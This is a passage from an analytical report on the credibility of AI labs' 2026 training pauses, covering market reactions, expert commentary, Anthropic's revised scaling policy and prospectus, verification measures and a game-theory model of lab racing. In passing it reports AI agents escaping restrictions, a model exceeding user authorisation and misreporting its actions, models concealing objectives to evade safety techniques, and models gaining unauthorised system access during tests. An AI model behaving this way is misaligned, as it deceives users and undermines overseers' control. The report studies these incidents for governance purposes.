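Journalists had little evidence for choosing among these explanations. 김 (2026), in *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등"···앤트로픽, 하루 새 시총 252조원 증가*, credited the safety strategy and took the rise as a sign that investors now judge AI companies on trust as well as performance. 정 also reported the view that safety measures had raised trust in the company, but added that bargain hunters had probably helped. 金融界's *AI竞速"踩刹车"！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026) made perhaps the safest choice, mentioning the delay and the expected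 encryption result together and then giving the share price.

The gain is also too large for the delay to explain easily. Suppose investors valued the delay only because it might prevent a disaster that would make the company worthless. To add 14.4% to the company's value, the delay would have to reduce the probability of such a disaster by about 14 percentage points, which is a large reduction for a six-week delay. Lower spending can't explain the gain either. AiSeek puts Anthropic's expected spending over the coming year at about $70 billion, so even stopping all of it for six weeks would save only about $8 billion.

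Investors may even have disliked the delay. If it reduced Anthropic's value by 2%, or about $25 billion, the day's gain would have hidden the loss.

Investors may also have known about the delay already. Anthropic's pre-listing prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported this on 19 November, the day trading began. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress and affect its revenue growth. If this was the same delay, the share price reflected part of its cost from the first day, and the only news on 30 November was the January start date and the possible extension. If it was an earlier delay, investors still had reason to expect another.

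### Why Alphabet's rise is ambiguous

Alphabet, which owns Google, gained 7.4% on 30 November. That might look like a competitive effect, since a six-week delay gives Google's Gemini models time to catch up with Claude or pull ahead.

But Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic's shares rise. That stake probably explains little of Alphabet's increase. Suppose, for illustration, that Alphabet is worth $4 trillion and owns a tenth of Anthropic. Its share of Anthropic's $190 billion gain would be $19 billion, or about 0.5% of Alphabet's value. Subtracting that and the market's rise would leave about 5.5 percentage points of Alphabet's increase.

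The rest of Alphabet's rise could have causes other than Anthropic's lost time, so it does not measure what that time was worth. Alphabet is one of Anthropic's cloud partners, so investors who became more optimistic about Anthropic would also expect more business for Google. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Other technology companies also rose sharply that day, including the data storage maker Seagate, which gained 10.6%, so part of Alphabet's rise may reflect a general recovery in demand for AI shares.

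If investors had mainly expected customers to move from Anthropic to Google, Anthropic's shares should have fallen. Both companies gained, so either that expectation was weak or other news outweighed it. Meta would be a better test because it builds competing models without owning a large stake in Anthropic, but its share price would still reflect the encryption news and the wider recovery.

### The sell-off on 14 September

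Share prices moved very differently when several labs talked about slowing down together. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for the AI industry to develop frontier models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies also build them, publicly agreed. Investors could first trade on the news on Monday.

Trading began in Asia. The Japanese investment company SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell more than 12% during the day, and the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell more than 5% and 3.6%, according to 财联社's *AI领头羊"放慢节奏影响几何？* (2026). The American prices in the table are closing prices for the chip companies, from 郑's *AI减速论"砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), and morning prices for the companies that buy the chips, from Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

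| Company | Main connection to AI | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Makes machines that produce chips | −7.25% | Close |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.25% | Close |
| Broadcom | AI and networking chips | −4.77% | Close |
| AMD | AI chips | −4.4% | Close |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.36% | Close |
| Amazon | Builds data centres | About −1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | Builds data centres and models | About +1.4% | Morning |
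| Microsoft | Builds data centres | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | Builds data centres and models | Almost +2% | Morning |
| Nasdaq Composite | Broad index | −0.56% | Close |

Shares in the five chip companies fell an average of 4.4 percentage points more than the Nasdaq. Nvidia's market value fell by more than $170 billion. The morning prices are less reliable because the shares may have closed higher or lower. AMD, for example, was down 5% to 6% in the morning but recovered slightly by the close.

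Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson attributed the split to capital spending. If AI keeps improving rapidly, companies such as Microsoft and Google will have to keep building data centres. If it slows, they can stop adding capacity and earn money from what they have already built. Their profits might keep growing while their spending falls. Chipmakers would lose revenue because their customers would be spending less. Luria compared this with Amazon after the pandemic, when building fewer warehouses left the company with much more cash.

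If this explanation is right, shares in companies that make equipment for chip factories should fall further than shares in chipmakers. Suppose chipmakers plan to raise output from 100 units to 120, then find that customers want only 110. They will sell about 8% fewer chips than planned but need only half as many extra machines. ASML's shares did fall more than twice as far as Nvidia's. Shares in Aixtron, a German equipment maker, fell 11.24%.

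If the explanation is right, the biggest spenders should also have gained, and three of the four did. The exception, Amazon, rents computers to other companies, including Anthropic, so investors may have thought it would lose more in sales than it saved on construction. But Microsoft and Google rent out computers too, so this doesn't fully explain why only Amazon fell.

SoftBank's fall is harder to explain by lower spending alone. SoftBank is a large shareholder in OpenAI, so it should have benefited if a slowdown simply saved the labs money. Investors may have thought slower progress would reduce OpenAI's future profits by more than it reduced its costs. But SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, so its share price depends on the prospects of both the labs and their suppliers.

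Ives suggested instead that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. This would explain why Meta and Alphabet rose, but not why chipmakers fell, because companies trying to catch up would need more chips. Lower capital spending accounts for both movements, so it is the better explanation. Emmanuel Cau, head of European equity strategy at Barclays, also said people were asking whether such spending would fall or grow more slowly for the sake of safety.

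Other events may account for some of the losses. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Higher rates tend to lower the value of all fast-growing companies, so they explain the general fall better than they explain why chipmakers' shares moved differently from those of their customers.

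A better alternative explanation is that investors were already worried about spending on AI. Nvidia had lost about 5% in the four sessions before Amodei's essay appeared. American chip shares were down 14% since the Nasdaq 100's peak in June, while the S&P 500 had risen slightly. The weekend's statements may have given investors a new reason to keep selling shares they already doubted. Chip shares also usually move together, so the five chip companies' losses are not independent pieces of evidence.

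Several strategists thought the market was wrong about spending. Billy Leung of Global X Management said that a slower pace would not change spending on chips, power and infrastructure, but would give companies more time to make money from existing models. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank expected projects already under way to protect suppliers of memory, networking, cooling and power equipment. Their objections suggest that the fall in prices overstated how much spending would drop, but they aren't evidence that investors sold for some other reason.

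No lab halted anything on 14 September. Luria pointed out that none had announced a moratorium on training, and said that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". The falls in share prices therefore reflected a change in investors' expectations. If a real industry-wide slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by 30%, a fall of about 3% would mean that investors had raised the probability of one by about ten percentage points. So they could have sold some shares even if they found the labs' statements quite unconvincing.

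### A lone halt and a collective slowdown

A halt at one lab should do little harm to chipmakers. The lab can use its computers for other work, and its rivals have no reason to order fewer chips. They may even order more to take advantage of the delay. In a collective slowdown, each lab would have less to fear because none would fall behind, but the chipmakers' big customers could all cut their orders at once, leaving no other buyers to make up the difference.

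The closing prices of four chip companies on the two dates fit this account. The table shows each company's return minus the Nasdaq's.

| Company | 14 September, talk of a collective slowdown | 30 November, Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −2.8% | −0.1% |
| AMD | −3.8% | −0.7% |
| Broadcom | −4.2% | +2.4% |
| Micron | −4.7% | +5.3% |
| Average | −3.9% | +1.7% |

Chipmakers' shares clearly fell in September but on average did not fall in November. The 30 November news, however, went beyond one lab's halt. AP reported that Amodei's essay that day also called for an industry-wide slowdown and more regulation. OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits for all labs. If talk of a collective slowdown always lowered chip shares, they should have fallen again.

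Investors may have reacted less because, by late November, the labs had been talking about slowing down for more than two months while continuing to build. The encryption report may also have made AI look more valuable. And chip shares had more room to recover, since Nvidia had lost over 25% in November, its worst month since April 2022. Any of these could explain the difference, even if investors never considered whether one lab was stopping or several.

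The two dates are also weak evidence of how a collective slowdown would affect the labs themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares in September. Anthropic's shareholders might welcome a slowdown that rivals had to join, because the company has committed to spending almost $901 billion by 2045 and investors were already uneasy about the cost of AI. The shareholders would have less reason to welcome a delay that left Google and OpenAI free to continue.

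### OpenAI's halts and its partners' shares

OpenAI is private, so investors' reactions to its halts can appear only in the shares of its partners and suppliers. It is unclear whether those shares reacted to the August pause. A headline alongside 郑's article shows that by 25 August Nvidia had fallen for seven sessions in a row. Counting back seven sessions from 24 August, the last full trading day before that, puts the first fall on 14 August, two sessions before OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August. The pause can't have started the decline unless the news had leaked, and investors were also nervous about Nvidia's upcoming financial results.

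On 27 August Nvidia's shares rose 8.74%, adding $441.5 billion to its value, after it reported results and forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year. Any loss caused by OpenAI's pause would be very hard to separate from that gain and from a slide that began earlier. The forecast is more useful evidence, because it shows that nine days after the disclosure Nvidia's managers still expected customers to buy far more chips. They evidently did not see a two-week pause at one lab as the start of a general slowdown.

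OpenAI announced its second training halt on Friday 25 September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra on Monday 28 September, the next trading day. A standard three-day window around either announcement would include both, so their effects on share prices are hard to separate. The window would also include OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites, and investors' expectations for the White House meeting on Tuesday.

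Even without these complications, the effect on the share price of a partner as large as Microsoft would probably be too small to distinguish from normal daily movement. A smaller partner that depended heavily on OpenAI might show a larger effect, but its shares would probably be more volatile too. If Microsoft's share price had barely moved after the cancellation, investors could still have lowered their valuation of OpenAI by tens of billions of dollars.

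## What makes a lab's pause believable?

Investors' reactions to the 2026 halts are hard to interpret because so much else was moving share prices at the time. The reactions of scientists, safety researchers and commentators are clearer because they gave reasons for their verdicts. Few doubted that the labs had really stopped something, but they disagreed about whether the halts were large enough to matter and whether anyone should rely on a company to decide when to stop.

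### What observers made of the halts

Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed.

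But they did not think the decision was enough. Barez wanted independent oversight because outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had reached it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and complained that the more AI companies talked about slowing down, the less changed. Without such limits, a company that cancels one model can still release the next. Baronchelli noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

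Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar point about the summer's pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said companies had to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

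People who fear that AI will soon become catastrophically dangerous responded less favorably to Anthropic's November delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this was probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

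Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought more highly of Anthropic's rule requiring it to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. If the company followed the rule throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) treats even this delay as trivial. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the November essay, Häggström revised Amodei's proposed speed to 85 km/h.

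Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" relative to Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland was estimating how much time the world would gain. A company could lose much of its lead through a delay that does little for anyone's safety. But if Lifland's estimate also describes how far Anthropic will fall behind, the company gave up less of its lead than the six-week figure suggests, and the delay is weaker evidence of its sincerity.

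Other critics saw self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the proposals in Amodei's September essay all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt tests it already used. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but thought it came second to commercial ambition, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling and of seeking rules that would favour their employers, and asked why the labs needed a government to stop work they could stop themselves.

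Karpf added that readers would see responsible leadership in the essay if they trusted Amodei and salesmanship if they did not. In signalling theory terms, the essay is close to a neutral signal.

A fourth group thought sincerity mattered less than it seemed. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argued that for AI companies, "Safety is the product." OpenAI would not last long if its models were unreliable, so it had to stop and fix them. On this view, the August pause is easy to believe because it made business sense, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were also reliable and profitable.

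### The labs' own case

Labs answer these doubts mainly by pointing to what they have given up. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" sacrificed revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop building AI altogether if it concluded that nobody could build it safely. OpenAI likewise stressed that its September pause hurt its competitive position.

A company choosing its own examples will choose favorable ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gave a more mixed account of the record, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes acts because it is forced to.

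Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pointed out that Anthropic's warnings had led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators. A company that only wanted good publicity might have chosen a less controversial message. But a warning that its models are dangerously powerful may impress the businesses that buy them, so the company could still benefit overall despite the accusations.

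### Rival explanations

OpenAI was short of computing power in September, when it closed ChatGPT Pro to new customers. Pausing training can free computers to serve customers, so the shortage is a serious alternative explanation for that month's halt. It is a poor explanation for the August halt, because that two-week stop in reinforcement learning had ended by 18 August, before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model whose popularity caused the shortage.

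Even in September, the shortage does not explain everything OpenAI did. The company abandoned a training run and started a new one, which wasted the computing power it had already used. It also cut off internet access when it resumed, which was a sensible response to agents escaping their restrictions but did nothing to relieve a shortage of computers. The shortage may still have made the decision to halt training easier, because OpenAI gave up less if it needed some of those computers for paying customers.

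The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to distinguish from an ordinary quality failure. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that OpenAI had planned an October launch and that people expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help.

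The model was better at some things and worse at others, so OpenAI was apparently not disguising a weak model as a dangerous one. But unauthorised actions and false reports also make a model a worse product. A company that cared only about sales might have cancelled it too, especially with GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna all launched that same month. There is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI found a real problem, but only weak evidence that it put safety ahead of profit.

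Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed either this delay or a similar earlier one. That weakens the suspicion, raised by its share sale, that the company kept quiet about the delay until it had investors' money.

The other suspicion is that Anthropic announced the delay to support its share price, which had fallen below the offer price the week before. Delaying the next product would be an odd way to do this, since investors could easily have taken it badly, and the price had already recovered by the Friday before the announcement. The share sale might help explain when and how prominently Amodei announced the delay, but it does not explain why Anthropic would use computers reserved for a major training run for other work for six weeks.

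A shortage of computing power could be such a reason. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic admitted underestimating its computing needs in the past. There is no direct evidence that a shortage caused the November delay, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing how the company used its computers in December.

### Checking "too dangerous to release" later

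A claim that a model is too dangerous to release is partly a prediction, so outsiders can sometimes check it afterwards. They can see whether people misuse the model once it is available, how soon others build something similar, and whether independent tests find the ability that worried the lab.

GPT-2 did not prove as dangerous as OpenAI had feared. In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced it, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released its own full model in November, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public.

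OpenAI may still have been sincere. It could not know in February how people would use the model, and a small chance of serious harm might have justified waiting even though no harm followed. Releasing smaller versions first was a reasonable way to find out. But later sceptics could cite the episode as a precedent in which a lab called a model dangerous, attracted enormous publicity and then released it without any obvious disaster.

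Anthropic's main reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview has better support. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, published in June 2026, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws by turning them into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. The review therefore gives less support to the idea that Mythos Preview would greatly help the selected organisations that used it to find and close weaknesses, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* describes.

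The estimate also suggests that the restriction could have been useful until about November, when other labs would have similar models if the trend continued. Anthropic sold a model of the same class, with extra safeguards, after only two months. Either the safeguards had removed enough of the danger, or the company was willing to give up much of the head start it had given defenders. Epoch AI's findings don't show which explanation is right, because they cover the model's capabilities and not Anthropic's reasons.

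GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to check than either, because the public never got to use it and the later GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model. OpenAI could still let outside researchers repeat the two evaluations. Barez warned against training a model only to do better on the tests that exposed a problem, and wanted evidence that any improvement held in other situations.

### Six tests of a halt

Observers can judge a halt without first deciding whether they trust the company. They can ask whether:

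- the lab gave up something that outsiders can see
- anyone outside can verify that the work stopped
- the lab's stated reason makes it look bad, since companies seldom invent faults in their own products
- a different explanation fits the facts better
- the lab said what would have to change before it resumed
- the halt matches what the lab had previously promised.

The table applies these tests to the seven main halts.

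| Halt | Visible cost | Verifiable stop | Unflattering reason | Best alternative explanation | Condition for resuming | Earlier promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Low, as OpenAI sold no products | Yes | No | Publicity | A review after six months | Its 2018 charter said it would publish less |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April | Two months of general sales | Yes | No | Publicity | Better safeguards | Went beyond its written policy |
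| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of RL, longer for the largest run | No, disclosed late | Yes | Repairs it needed anyway | Moving work to more secure systems | Had promised to pause "Critical" models |
| Anthropic, summer | Weeks of riskier RL | No, disclosed late | Yes | Repairs it needed anyway | Monitoring and stronger sandboxes | Had seen no immediate need to pause |
| OpenAI, 25 September | An abandoned training run | No | Yes | Computing shortage, a partial fit | "Additional safeguards" | Fits its August account |
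| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned October launch | Yes, for sales | Yes | Quality failure, a good fit | An unspecified "bar" | Fits Altman's talk of slowing down |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | Not yet | Slightly | Computing shortage, no direct evidence | Enough progress by January | Mixed |

No halt passes every test, and counting the passes would be misleading because some tests matter much more than others. If nobody can tell whether the work stopped, the high cost of stopping is only a claim. A stated condition for resuming adds little credibility if only the lab can judge whether it has met it, as with OpenAI's "additional safeguards".

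Withheld releases are the easiest to verify, because anyone can see that a model is not on sale. But the reason labs gave for withholding GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, that the models were extraordinarily powerful, was also flattering to the labs. The reasons for the training pauses were less flattering, but outsiders learned of two of those pauses only when they were largely over. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision was visible and the reason was embarrassing. It would be the most convincing case, except that an ordinary company would have made the same choice.

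An embarrassing reason for a pause is also less persuasive when the public would have learned of the problem anyway. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face break-in secret for long, because the victim knew about it. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in. A company with a lapse like that has to repair its systems whether or not it is cautious. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's November delay followed no such discovery, so it would be better evidence of caution if outsiders could confirm the details.

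### Did Anthropic's pledge to pause bind it?

A promise made in advance should help with the last two tests, because the lab states its conditions before it knows what it will have to give up to meet them. Anthropic made the best-known such promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. The company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

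On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The new version of its policy keeps the existing safeguards, including those against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. But it turns several of the more demanding future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. In exchange, Anthropic promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it described as "no hard commitments".

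Anthropic's old pledge was never as firm as it sounded. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Frontier labs are usually only months apart, so that condition could easily have been met when the pledge became hard to keep.

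Anthropic's main reason for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy was that a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

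Karnofsky also thought a pause by one lab might persuade nobody. A lab can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can show that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections against misuse in weapons development because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this "grey zone" would probably seem to be "crying wolf". Karnofsky did not rule out that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he opposed committing to one in advance.

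The pledge had also distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Economists would expect a penalty for reporting bad news to make the reports less reliable.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change to that policy, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer put any value on labs' safety commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the labs, said the policy had always been empty. One reader wanted to give Yudkowsky credit for predicting this but first asked where he had made the prediction.

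Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were more sympathetic. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they feared that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They also said that a company that blames the lack of a collective solution ought to campaign harder for regulation.

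The revision is strong evidence that a lab's pledge to pause will not hold if keeping it becomes very expensive and the lab can rewrite it. Such policies may still affect what a lab does. Karnofsky credits the old one with pushing many teams inside Anthropic to make its models harder to trick into helping with weapons. Fear of embarrassment seems to have changed how the company spent its effort, but it was not enough to make the company pause for years.

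The new policy no longer mentioned hacking, which the old one had listed as a capability under assessment. About six weeks later, in April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In November it delayed pretraining, largely to improve the protection of its weights, an area in which it had weakened its commitments. It did not make that delay depend on rivals. So Anthropic halted models more often after it dropped the pledge than before, probably because the models had become more dangerous. Reading the policy would have done little to help outsiders predict a halt.

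### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful check on its public statements, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading the people who buy its shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use. Anthropic would decide case by case. With this warning, Anthropic tells shareholders that they may lose money if it delays a model for safety, without promising the public that it will do so.

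The warnings about the technology were much stronger. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. It also warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Mills adds that the company admitted its models' capabilities might advance faster than the matching safeguards, and disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests.

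These admissions are unflattering, but companies include long lists of risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list runs to almost 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. A reader cannot easily tell which risks worry the company most. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic also seemed unwilling to slow its development alone, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to improve its own AI.

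A month later Anthropic did slow down alone, though only by about six weeks. This is modest evidence in the company's favour, because it is a little more than Mowshowitz's reading would have led investors to expect. A sceptic could still say that the delay was too small to contradict what investors had read.

### Ways to make a pause easier to believe

**Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They are supposed to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and Lifland supports making it mandatory.

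Karpf doubts that evaluators at a lab can stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government backing. The evaluators depend on the company for access and may hope for a job there that pays several times as much. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

This objection is more serious for some tasks than others. Judging whether a new model is safe takes expertise, and a friendly evaluator could interpret the evidence in the company's favor. Confirming that a large training run has not started is much simpler, because an evaluator with access to the company's computing records would mostly be checking a fact. The evaluators could make Anthropic's November delay considerably more credible by publishing what those records show, provided the company could not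 veto the report.

A lab can make a pause more believable by publishing in advance what evidence would make it stop and what it must achieve before it restarts. Sharma recommends that boards also decide who may override a pause, and that this person record the reasons before the release. Anthropic's experience with its RSP suggests that someone outside the lab should judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the lab will be tempted to decide that it hasn't. It also suggests that the required safeguards should be achievable, or the lab will change the rule when a model crosses the threshold. For the November delay, Anthropic could have named the security and alignment work it had to finish before January.

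**Public-benefit governance.** As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole.

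This arrangement protects a pause from impatient investors, who cannot outvote the founders. That protection matters because analysts might criticise a cautious company as slow, as SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would pay less for the shares because of the public-benefit duty, so the duty may also have cost the company money.

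The arrangement does much less to make reluctant founders pause. Under the RSP, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, a stake that would be worth many billions of dollars. Anthropic's governance is therefore better evidence that it could pause against investors' wishes than that it would choose to.

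Sharma also advises boards, before approving a launch, to model what a 90-day pause would cost. A company that would face a financial crisis after three months cannot credibly threaten to stop for that long, whoever has the authority to order it.

**Liability for misleading investors.** In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if the offering documents contain an important false statement, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For later statements, such as an essay by the chief executive, they generally have to show that the speaker knew the claim was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Going public therefore gave Anthropic a new reason to be truthful about its pauses, though it also added pressure to avoid them. OpenAI faces some legal risk too, because the rules against fraud cover private share sales.

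The threat of a lawsuit makes some parts of a statement about a pause more believable than others. Investors' lawyers could check company records to see whether Anthropic had started pretraining by 30 November. The plan to start in January is a forecast, which companies can usually change without penalty if they gave adequate warnings. Investors would need internal documents to disprove the claim that safety was the reason for the pause. They can recover only their own losses, so the threat of a lawsuit would be weakest if a false claim about safety endangered the public without affecting the share price.

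## How do rival labs respond when one stops?

A lab that learns of a rival's pause can pause too, carry on as planned, or use the time to get ahead. Its choice depends largely on whether it thinks the danger that led its rival to pause also exists in its own work. Whether the two labs share that danger also affects its share price.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

Suppose two similar labs, A and B, each choose either to pause or to race, which means developing new models at full speed. If both pause or both race, each earns $50 billion. If only one races, it earns $60 billion and the other earns $30 billion. But each lab that races has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out both labs' profits, perhaps because governments then ban such models. The table shows expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

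| Risk of 10% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | 27, 54 |
| A races | 54, 27 | 40.5, 40.5 |

Lab A earns more by racing than by pausing, whatever lab B does: 54 instead of 50 if B pauses, and 40.5 instead of 27 if B races. The same is true of B, so B has no reason to follow if A pauses alone. Both labs therefore race, although each would earn more if both paused, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

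Now suppose both labs learn that the danger comes from a training method they share, and that the risk is really 20%.

| Risk of 20% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | 24, 48 |
| A races | 48, 24 | 32, 32 |

A lab still does better by racing if its rival races (32 against 24), but it now does better by pausing if its rival pauses (50 against 48). This is an assurance game, in which each lab wants to do what the other does. If B can see that A has paused and expects A to stay paused, B should pause too.

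With these figures, the game changes once the risk passes about 17%. Above 40%, a lab should pause even if its rival races.

An assurance game can still end badly if the labs can't observe each other. At a risk of 20%, a lab should pause only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too, because it loses far more by pausing alone than it gains if both pause. At a risk of 30%, it needs to be only about 30% sure.

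Both labs also have to learn that the risk is higher. If A knows the risk is 20% but B still thinks it is 10%, B will race, and A will do better to race too. So A has a selfish reason to share evidence of danger. But B has reason to be suspicious, because in the first table A would gain $13.5 billion by scaring B into pausing while A kept racing. B should find the warning more convincing if A has already stopped.

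In both tables, a pause by A reduces what B gains by racing. B might still speed up if it could launch a product while A had nothing new to offer, or if it had given up on catching A and now saw a chance. B is most likely to speed up when it thinks the fault is limited to A.

### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If the winner takes precautions at level s, its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI is unsafe, everyone gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, so e measures how much it minds losing.

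When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can afford precautions only up to:

s = Δ/e

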